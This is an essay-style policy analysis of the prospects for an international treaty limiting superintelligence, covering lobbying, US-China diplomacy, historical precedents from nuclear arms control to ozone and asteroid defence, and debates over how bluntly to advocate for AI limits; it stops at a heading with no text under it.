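The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in the four years to 2025, when it reached $175 million, according to Chatham House. In Washington, Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 in 2023. Campaign money has grown faster. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

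These figures don't show how much anyone has spent to prevent a superintelligence treaty. Meta also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's safety, and the Brussels total covers all digital policy. Companies have hardly needed to fight such a treaty, since neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed one. Money would matter more if a treaty neared a vote, because a fund could block it by winning over only 34 senators. But the November votes on data centres showed that well-funded companies can lose when voters care enough.

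Governments sometimes lobby against limits themselves. France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act because they worried about their own companies' competitiveness.

### Who would negotiate?

American officials hoped to set up a joint working group with China, staffed by people with technical expertise and authority to negotiate, before Xi's visit in September 2026. Instead, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, AI became one topic at a trade meeting between Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a finance ministry should not set technical norms for AI safety. The institute, a free-market think tank, fears that finance officials would agree to binding commitments because these look like achievements at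 a summit.

The American and Chinese governments both lack suitable institutions. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order began a process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes that process as voluntary, contested and incomplete. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake in AI safety, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The Asia Society therefore expects a gradual process that takes at least one to two years and leads to several kinds of agreement rather than a single arms-control treaty.

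Diplomats have also been slow to notice AI's importance. Leicht points to a Biden-era rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to American AI chips, with India in the second tier and the EU divided between two. He would have expected governments that understood the stakes to hold emergency meetings and make counter-offers, but he saw little of either. Chatham House described AI as still a peripheral concern to decision-makers. That no longer fits leaders such as Burnham, though a prime minister's interest does not immediately produce officials who can negotiate the details.

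Warnings about superintelligence may also encourage governments to build it. The Harrises recall that around 2020 several people at Open Philanthropy advised them not to warn the US government. The funders feared that officials would hear that AI was powerful, ignore the danger and start their own Manhattan Project. The Harrises went ahead, and found the officials they met sceptical but reasonable. This is only their account, but the fear was sensible, because someone who learns that superintelligence is possible also learns what they could gain from it.

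### What Washington and Beijing have said

Trump doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. He rejects a slowdown, arguing that the United States leads, that strict rules would destroy the technology's potential, and that outside regulation threatens American sovereignty. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". In September he said of the competition with China that "whoever wins AI, wins", which in the terms of the game means he gives *W* a value close to 1.

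Beijing objects mainly to who is asking for a slowdown and on what terms. On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's call for one by warning against fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition", and by asking all parties to promote open and inclusive development (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

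Amodei had given them grounds for this, because his essay combined the slowdown with continued restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Hindustan Times reports an estimate that China already has only about one-seventh of America's computing power. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked in Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States maintains those chip restrictions. China's response therefore shows that it won't accept a slowdown that preserves an American lead, but not how it would respond to equal limits.

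China supports a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and governance through the United Nations, with fair access for developing countries, according to Khaama Press' *China warns against AI “fearmongering,” says rivalry threatens global AI governance*. This would give China more influence than an American-led scheme, but it includes no limit on how capable AI may become. In Shenzhen, Xi also asked for cooperation to prevent AI's security risks, which Trump could agree to without giving anything up.

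The United States and China each suspect that the other's proposals are a trick. At the Geneva talks in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The National Institute for Public Policy, by contrast, holds that China strongly prefers AI arms control because it is behind and expects to cheat. Americans who believe this would distrust China's acceptance of limits as much as its refusal.

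Seth Center, who led the American delegation in Geneva, told WVIA in *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that by September 2026 more Chinese researchers were taking the risks seriously and China's leaders were speaking about them more openly. But he thought Beijing might treat American doubts as an opportunity to sell Chinese models around the world while Americans argued among themselves.

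### Did advocates ask too early?

Leicht thinks that no major AI power yet wants a treaty the others could accept, and that advocates mistake this political problem for a design problem when they look for a treaty that could satisfy every country's interests. The United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help. Smaller countries have little leverage, and many fear losing access to American chips and models.

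A treaty also becomes harder to agree on the longer it takes to negotiate, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about a minor subject. When AI became politically important, senior politicians took over from the specialists and reopened compromises that had taken years to reach. International negotiations are more exposed to this problem because they are slower and involve more governments.

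Leicht's historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. Britain, the United States and Japan had kept competing to build battleships after the First World War, at great expense. According to Leicht, the race stopped when Britain could no longer afford it and the Americans had little need for more ships, not because of good arguments. The treaty limited the three countries' battleship tonnage to a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and the US Senate approved it by 74 votes to 1.

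This example supports him less clearly than he suggests. American politicians' incentives changed partly because people campaigned. Senator William Borah called for naval disarmament talks in December 1920, peace groups and newspapers took up the idea, and Congress endorsed the talks in 1921. Compliance with the treaty was also unusually easy to check without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide. Even so, navies began to compete in cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

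Leicht recommends preparing for what he calls "a posteriori" governance, meaning narrow agreements made in response to something that has already happened. He says experts should write short proposals that leaders can adopt separately in a crisis, and help possible mediators such as Switzerland and Qatar understand AI beforehand. Events in 2026 partly followed his prediction. After Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed Washington and Beijing, they began discussing one narrow subject, an emergency channel, through their leaders. Chatham House also expects lasting governance to emerge only from a crisis, but its report cites Leicht, so it isn't fully independent support.

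Under this approach, governments could act too late on superintelligence. One of the events he suggests they might respond to is its spread to rogue actors, and by then somebody would already have built it. If MIRI is right about the danger, no one would be alive to respond.

### Agreements made in worse conditions

Great powers have sometimes reached agreements despite their hostility. In May 1972 Richard Nixon signed limits on nuclear weapons in Moscow while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports that some American critics of China use this history to argue for AI agreements with a government they distrust. It argues that narrow deals between enemies won't be enough, and that security will require a better overall relationship.

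The R Street Institute draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. It praises the hotline between Moscow and Washington as a way to communicate in a crisis, not as a source of treaties. The hotline agreement did not require the two governments to sign anything further, but less than seven weeks after making it in June 1963, they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

Competition hasn't stopped countries from passing domestic AI laws. China has binding rules on deepfakes and on labelling AI-generated content, even though its companies compete with American ones. The EU, Japan and South Korea have passed AI laws too. This is good evidence against the claim that no country in a race will regulate itself. It is weaker evidence that a country would give up superintelligence, because a labelling rule puts little burden on a developer and doesn't let a rival win.

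Cold War agreements left each superpower with a large arsenal that could deter the other. A country that stopped short of superintelligence would have no comparable protection against a rival that secretly built it. The Cold War precedents therefore show that enemies can agree to legal limits, but they don't resolve the worry about cheating.

### What respectability would change

| Obstacle | If everyone found limits respectable |
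|---|---|
| The two-thirds vote in the Senate | This would shrink most, since senators could vote yes without looking extreme. Party loyalty could still cost votes. |
| Lobbying and campaign money | Companies would still spend, but would find fewer politicians willing to help them. |
| Officials' limited time | Leaders would give the subject more time. Training evaluators and inspectors would still take years. |
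| Rivalry between companies | A national law could end it at home. Foreign competitors would remain. |
| Low estimates of the danger | Many would remain, because a person can respect a proposal and think it unnecessary. |
| Fear that the other side will cheat | This would remain until inspections worked and both governments trusted them. |
| The advantage of winning | This would remain unless countries found a believable way to share the benefits. |

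The first three obstacles are largely about acceptability and the last two are not, so even strong public support is unlikely to produce a treaty on its own. Still, governments are unlikely to pay for inspection systems for an agreement that no official can safely propose. Once limits are respectable, a government can openly fund these systems and test them with the other side before either has promised to stop.

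## How did earlier far-fetched dangers come under international control?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing bombs in the atmosphere nine years after fallout became a public scandal. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer 13 years after two chemists warned about them. NASA committed itself to a serious search for dangerous asteroids 18 years after scientists blamed one for killing the dinosaurs. A striking event helped each time, but the remedies also required governments to give up fairly little, and other countries' compliance was easy to check or didn't matter. Plans that required great powers to give up more mostly failed, even after Hiroshima.

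### The first plan to control the atom

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read this in a newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He later urged colleagues to keep their research on fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. One of them, by Katja Grace, found that Szilard's secrecy campaign had limited or ambiguous success.

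In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt separately. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before anyone used it, so that the allies could agree on how to control it. In September the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed to have someone make sure Bohr wasn't leaking secrets.

The bombing of Hiroshima quickly made such ideas respectable. In an August 1946 Gallup poll, 54% of Americans supported turning the United Nations into a world government that controlled every country's armed forces, including those of the United States. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, found that proposals that would normally look naive or extreme got serious attention between 1944 and 1951.

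The most detailed of these proposals came from the American government. A committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal and advised on physics by Robert Oppenheimer. They saw "no prospect for security" in a ban on nuclear weapons enforced only by inspection and other police methods (quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*). They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any other uranium mining would then be a clear violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to guess its purpose. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) offered the scheme as "a place to begin".

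President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch added punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place. On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries ban the bomb at once and discuss controls afterwards. Each government wanted the other to take the risk first. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted on the plan that December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

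Historians disagree about whether Baruch wasted a real chance. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, says that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the consultants' version and rejected Baruch's immediately. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* finds no sign that the Soviets ever meant to negotiate. It cites a Soviet diplomat who privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. This is an American account, but it fits with the fact that Stalin was already running a crash programme to build a bomb, with help from spies at Los Alamos, so a gentler plan would probably have failed too.

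The plan also relied on the mistaken belief that uranium was rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much of it that no authority could have controlled all the mines. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was a weaker replacement that inspects nuclear material but doesn't own it. When OpenAI proposed a similar agency for AI in 2023, it was copying this weaker replacement rather than the original plan. Summerscales points out that Atoms for Peace, the American programme that led to the agency, also gave nuclear help to countries that later built weapons.

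### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on people in the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of the boat's crew became ill, and the radio operator died that September. A month after the explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. In Japan, more than 30 million people signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

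American politicians still treated a test ban as dangerous. When Adlai Stevenson proposed stopping hydrogen bomb tests during his 1956 presidential campaign, Vice-President Richard Nixon called the idea "catastrophic nonsense". Stevenson lost heavily, but evidence of harm kept growing. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, behaves like calcium, so children absorb it from milk into their bones and teeth. Volunteers and scientists in St Louis collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth, and their early results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels rose in the teeth of children born as testing increased.

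By 1958 President Eisenhower had also changed his position, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon tested the largest bomb ever exploded. Negotiators had been unable to agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three.

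The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. In June 1963 Kennedy announced talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban. The negotiators soon set aside the problem of inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. It banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. Eisenhower had proposed a similar partial ban in 1959. The talks took less than two weeks, and in September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

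The treaty ended most fallout, and with it most of the protest. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the air for years. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than a thousand further tests underground and kept improving their arsenals. A partial agreement on AI could have a similar effect. If governments stopped AI agents from breaking into companies' computers, the public might lose interest before anyone limited how capable the systems could become.

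The next large agreement was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries would give up nuclear weapons while five kept theirs. Hatz reports an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Moscow had seen the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in an American lead, and Beijing saw Amodei's proposed slowdown in much the same way in 2026.

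### The freeze movement and "The Day After"

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote a short appeal for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposed freeze was easy to understand and treated both sides equally. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York, and that autumn voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. In polls, about 70% of Americans supported a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one later that year.

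On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. President Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". But surveys of viewers found that their opinions on arms policy had changed little. Three days after the broadcast, the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany. A year later Reagan, who opposed the nuclear freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. As with AI in 2026, most voters agreed with the freeze but did not base their vote on it.

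The superpowers never adopted the freeze, but in 1987 they agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles, which went further than a freeze for that class of weapon. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, gives the protesters much of the credit. Other historians credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and needed to reduce military spending. Reagan had already begun to speak more gently about the Soviet Union in January 1984, which gives Wittner some support. But American protests probably could not have produced a treaty without a willing leader in Moscow.

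### Ozone: a warning from theory

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, seemed like ideal chemicals. They don't burn or poison people, and from the 1930s manufacturers used them in refrigerators and later in spray cans. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability was the problem. Nothing in the lower air destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of that light:

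Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

The industry attacked the theory. The trade magazine *Chemical Week* quoted the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, calling it "a science fiction tale". The American public took it more seriously and bought fewer spray cans. One large manufacturer gave up CFCs in 1975, and in 1978 the federal government banned them in most aerosols. The United States had acted within four years on a danger supported only by theory and laboratory measurements. Other propellants and pump sprays were cheap, which helped.

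After that, interest faded. Spray cans had been the visible use of CFCs, and many Americans thought the problem was solved, while companies sold more CFCs for cooling, foam and cleaning electronics. Scientists' estimates of future ozone loss also fell in the early 1980s. DuPont later said it had opposed more rules in those years because it expected any loss to be gradual and research to give answers fairly soon, so it thought there was time to wait. But some CFCs last for a century, so by the time anyone could measure the damage, decades more of it would be unavoidable.

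### The hole, the treaty and DuPont

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Two months earlier, governments had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research on the ozone layer but not to any cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

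Countries agreed to cut CFCs while the science was still in dispute. They signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. NASA announced the strongest evidence against CFCs two weeks later, after flying instruments through the polar air. The hole made the negotiators' work more urgent, but popular histories often go further and say that governments acted after it had proved the case against CFCs.

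The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply, and later a fund to help them pay for it. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that refused to join, which made staying out expensive. Governments could strengthen the limits as evidence arrived. In 1990 they agreed to phase these chemicals out entirely, and every UN member eventually joined the protocol.

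Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's pursuit of profit helped shape the Montreal Protocol. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont was well placed to sell the more expensive replacements. American producers also expected their government to regulate them whatever happened abroad, and preferred rules that would bind their European competitors too. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits.

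Years later, DuPont gave Congress a different account, saying that it had followed the science and committed itself to a phase-out in 1988, two years before governments required one. In early March 1988, the company's chairman refused senators' request for a rapid exit. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, quotes his view that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone was falling over populated areas as well as the Antarctic, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The new evidence seems to have caused that decision. But DuPont's support for a treaty in 1986 came before that evidence, and Maxwell and Briscoe's commercial explanation fits it better.

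CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue. A company that makes only advanced AI would have far more to lose from a ban on its product.

Cheating on the protocol was possible but hard to hide for long, because banned gases build up in the atmosphere, where no government can conceal them. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than it should, and others traced much of the excess to eastern China. Production then fell sharply. Duke University's account of the ozone story warns against calling the process easy, and adds that trust between individuals can change policy more than risk analysis does.

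### Asteroids and the giggle factor

In 1941 the astronomer Fletcher Watson described the danger of a large asteroid hitting the Earth, but almost nobody pursued the idea. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported unusual amounts of iridium, a metal common in asteroids, in rock from the time the dinosaurs died out. They concluded that an asteroid about six miles wide had caused the extinction, which implied that a similar impact could happen again.

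*History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) is an insider's account of the next decade. In 1981 NASA gathered astronomers, engineers and weapons experts in Snowmass, Colorado, to consider whether an impact could threaten civilisation and what anyone could do about it. They drafted a 90-page report, but it was never published. Some people suspected NASA of suppressing it because it discussed nuclear explosions in space. Chapman interviewed those involved and found instead that the chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and hadn't finished the report.

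Some of the neglect came from embarrassment. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions at first rejected a paper by Chapman and David Morrison on the present danger, partly because they feared it would distort discussion of the past. Comedians mocked Vice-President Dan Quayle when he expressed concern about asteroids. Astronomers called this reaction the "giggle factor".

Congress was more receptive. In 1990 George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, and his aide Terry Dawson got it to direct NASA to study how to find and deflect asteroids. In 1992 the search group proposed six telescopes, costing $50 million plus about $10 million a year, to find most of the dangerous objects in 25 years.

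The deflection group damaged the cause. It met behind closed doors at Los Alamos with Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, who wanted to practise on a real asteroid. Newspapers suspected that weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy after the Cold War, and that astronomers wanted telescopes. NASA published very few copies of both reports. Mellor's *Colliding Worlds* (2007) later linked asteroid research to the effort to make war in space look legitimate. Carl Sagan accepted that asteroids were a danger but feared deflection technology, because it could also be used to push an asteroid towards the Earth.

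In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. Congress asked NASA for a new search plan before the impacts had finished. NASA delivered the plan in August 1995 but recommended against starting the search, for budget reasons, and Congress held no hearings on it. Public fascination had lasted about as long as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict.

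Congress returned to the subject in 1998, after a mistaken announcement that an asteroid a mile wide might hit Earth in 2028. Two films about impacts came out that summer. At a hearing in May, Chapman (1998) testified in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* that astronomers had found only 12% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre. He put an American's chance of dying in an impact at about 1 in 20,000, the same as in an airliner crash. According to a NASA memo on the hearing, *Asteroids* (1998), the agency promised to find 90% of the large objects within ten years and had doubled the budget to $3 million.

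Chapman's testimony shows that NASA had put the search for near-Earth objects in its own strategic plan before Congress acted, but without money for it. Congress's main contribution was to embarrass the agency into paying for the search. Later accounts simplify this. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* says that Congress directed NASA to do the search.

The search for dangerous asteroids received funding before the ridicule ended. *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists* (Lyman, 2003) reported that an OECD official still called the giggle factor the biggest barrier. NASA reached its search goal at the end of 2010, about two years late. The largest increase in funding had little to do with fear of an impact. According to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), NASA was spending less than $4 million a year on the search as late as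 2009. The budget reached $40 million in 2014 because President Obama wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid. In 2022, a NASA spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

The danger from asteroids still isn't under international control. Astronomers in many countries share observations, but Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin say in *Enabling planetary defense* (2026) that the world needs agreements that are ready to use. They point to an asteroid found in December 2024 that at first seemed to have a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. No treaty settles who would decide whether to deflect such an object, or who would be responsible if the attempt moved the impact from one country to another.

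### Solar geoengineering: breaking a taboo

In August 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, published an essay in the journal *Climatic Change*. He suggested research on cooling the planet by putting sulphur into the stratosphere, where it would reflect some sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had briefly cooled the world by about half a degree in this way. The idea was decades old, but most climate scientists avoided it because they feared it would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. Some of Crutzen's colleagues tried to stop the essay from being published.

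Crutzen wrote that he much preferred deep cuts in emissions, but called the hope for them a pious wish. His reputation made the subject safer for others to discuss, and within three years Britain's Royal Society published a full report on it. This is probably the clearest case of one respected person changing what a scientific field could discuss.

He couldn't control where the discussion went next, because opening a subject to discussion also opens it to opponents and conspiracy theorists. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation, a state-owned company, called off a Harvard balloon flight after Saami representatives and environmental groups objected, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. A group of academics began campaigning in 2022 for an international agreement never to use the technology. Mexico announced in 2023 that it would ban experiments, after an American start-up released sulphur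 there without permission. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024 and Florida in 2025, with support from people who believe that aircraft already spray the population with chemicals.

### Mirror life: a warning from the people who might have built it

Many biological molecules exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses only left-handed amino acids to build its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise molecules by shape, so they might fail to stop it, and it could spread through people, animals and plants.

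In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. They thought the technology was at least ten years away. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages, which gave critics details to check. Several of the scientists had worked towards making mirror cells and gave it up. *WIRED* had raised a similar danger in 2010 with little effect, which suggests that the people giving the warning mattered as much as the idea.

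As with superintelligence, the warning about mirror life came before anyone could build it. But mirror cells were unusually easy to give up. Biologists could easily move to other projects, no company depended on the cells, and no government expected a military advantage from them. Even so, by the end of 2025 there was still no known law against making them, and restraint was only voluntary.

### Comparing the cases

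The table includes two nuclear proposals that failed as well as the successes. The cost and verification entries are the author's judgements.

| Danger and remedy | Years from warning to first rule or programme | Visible harm? | Cost to powerful interests | Ease of verification | Ready proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: international ownership | Never, after Bohr's appeal in 1944 | Yes, two destroyed cities | Very high | Hard | Yes, 1946 |
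| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere: ban | 9 (1954–1963) | Yes, fallout | Low, since tests moved underground | Easy from a distance | Yes, 1959 |
| Nuclear arsenals: freeze | Never, after Forsberg's appeal in 1980 | Nothing new | High | Disputed | Yes, 1980 |
| Ozone loss: limits on CFCs | 4 to the US aerosol ban, 13 to the treaty | Yes, the hole from 1985 | Low to moderate | Fairly easy | Yes, before Montreal |
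| Asteroids: search programme | 18 (1980–1998) | Only on Jupiter | Very low | Not needed | Yes, 1992 |
| Solar geoengineering: ban | No worldwide rule; 18 to Tennessee's law | No | Low | Easy at full scale | Partly |
| Mirror life: ban | None by the end of 2025 | No | Low | Hard, since laboratories are small | Yes, 2024 |
| Superintelligence: ban | None by December 2026 | Break-ins, but no catastrophe | Very high | Disputed | Yes, MIRI's draft |

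Almost every case had a ready proposal, including the failures, so a proposal may be necessary but isn't enough. Visible harm doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures either. Hiroshima was the most visible harm in any of these cases, and the plan that followed it failed. NASA began its search for asteroids even though none had killed a large number of people in recorded history.

The successes and failures differ more clearly in how much the parties had to give up. The three successes required relatively little sacrifice from the governments and companies that had to agree, while the two failed nuclear plans would have taken away weapons that leaders thought they needed. Superintelligence resembles the failures in this respect, because several governments and companies hope it will bring them enormous wealth or a decisive military advantage.

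Among the failures, the attempt to control the bomb in 1946 looks most like the case of superintelligence. As then, two powers would have to agree even though one is ahead and each fears that the other would cheat. But there has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima, and AI, unlike the bomb, is useful in almost every industry. Hatz cites critics who add that AI is harder to detect and that private companies build it. Hatz replies that the comparison can still show which policies won't work and make ambitious ones easier to discuss.

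The test ban suggests that countries that distrust each other can start by banning what each can already observe the other doing. Large data centres are easier to see than small research teams, so a first agreement might cover only the largest training runs. The test ban also shows the risk that work will continue in areas nobody has agreed to check.

Like CFCs, the most advanced AI comes from a few companies, some of which might accept limits that also applied to their competitors. But CFC makers had a substitute to sell. The nearest equivalent would be AI built for particular tasks, such as finding drugs, that stops well short of superintelligence. If companies could earn most of the same money from such AI, a ban on superintelligence would cost them much less. Nobody has shown that they could, and a government that wants superintelligence for military power wouldn't accept the substitute.

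The asteroid case is a good argument for small early steps. Sagan and Ostro wrote in 1994 that assessing the danger was worthwhile partly because it was cheap. Research on how to inspect data centres would also be cheap and would harm nobody's business. But nobody owns asteroids, and no country falls behind by looking for them. NASA's programme therefore shows how work on a mocked danger can get funded, but not how to make a company or a rival state stop developing superintelligence.

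### Why a few successes prove little

Like many histories of the Overton window, this list favours warnings that people eventually took seriously. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) has a similar bias because it draws lessons from existing security agreements, which leaves out proposals that were never signed.

Including climate change would have made the picture less encouraging. Scientific advisers warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965. The harm is now visible, emissions can be measured, and diplomats tried to copy the ozone treaty. Yet the first binding limits came in 1997, 32 years after the warning, and global emissions kept rising. Fossil fuels were far more valuable than CFCs and much harder to replace.

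Some far-fetched dangers have not materialised. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". Governments never imposed controls on such machines, and nobody has built one. Drexler later called the scenario unlikely. Rowland and Molina's warning was right even though it sounded like science fiction, but sounding like science fiction doesn't make a warning more likely to be right.

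These intervals depend heavily on the starting date. Counting from Watson in 1941 gives 57 years for the asteroid search instead of 18, and counting from Bohr in 1944 gives 19 years for the test ban instead of nine. No one could use an average of such figures to work out how long a treaty on superintelligence should take.

The cases are also not independent. The Alvarez team's idea of a sky darkened by dust influenced research in the early 1980s on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Crutzen co-wrote an early paper on that smoke, and Sagan helped publicize the danger while the nuclear freeze movement was at its height. A small circle of atmospheric and planetary scientists, already prominent and mostly American or European, worked on several of these dangers. Their success may have depended a good deal on who they were and how much governments then trusted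 scientists.

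## Do blunt demands or modest ones move opinion further?

People who want stronger limits on AI disagree about how to ask for them. Some say openly that superintelligence could kill everyone and ask governments to halt its development. Others avoid mentioning extinction and work for narrow laws they think can pass. The blunt side has shown that many politicians will sign a statement that mentions extinction, but not that demanding a halt makes modest laws easier to pass. The best-known experiments on the question give little reason to expect that it does.

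### The case for saying it plainly

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it." It wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and fears that ordinary legislative bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise. Many other organisations already take the pragmatic approach, though MIRI claims that many of their staff privately agree with MIRI. It also thinks that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that a weaker message could never persuade a government to do something so drastic. MIRI accepted that it might lose some invitations by being blunt. It also made one milder request, for an "off switch", meaning the rules and controls that governments would need to halt dangerous development later.

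In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and treat the idea as shameful too. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak frankly. The boldest suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that the process could start in as little as three years.

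Soares also points to the praise for his book with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they asked for endorsements, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. But most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so publicly. Those members may have been hiding their real views in public, which is called preference falsification, or their private praise may just have been politeness to an author.

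Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying plan, is more confident. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), he argues that policy groups worry about respectability because they think politicians are hard to persuade. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest step, because people already want to stay alive and politicians just lack information. He blames "the Spectre", his name for incentives that keep offering worried people a respectable alternative to talking about extinction. For example, an engineer can join an AI company's safety team, and a donor can fund a think tank that seldom mentions extinction. This explanation is hard to test, because someone who honestly believed safety research was more useful would make the same choices.

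### The case for small wins

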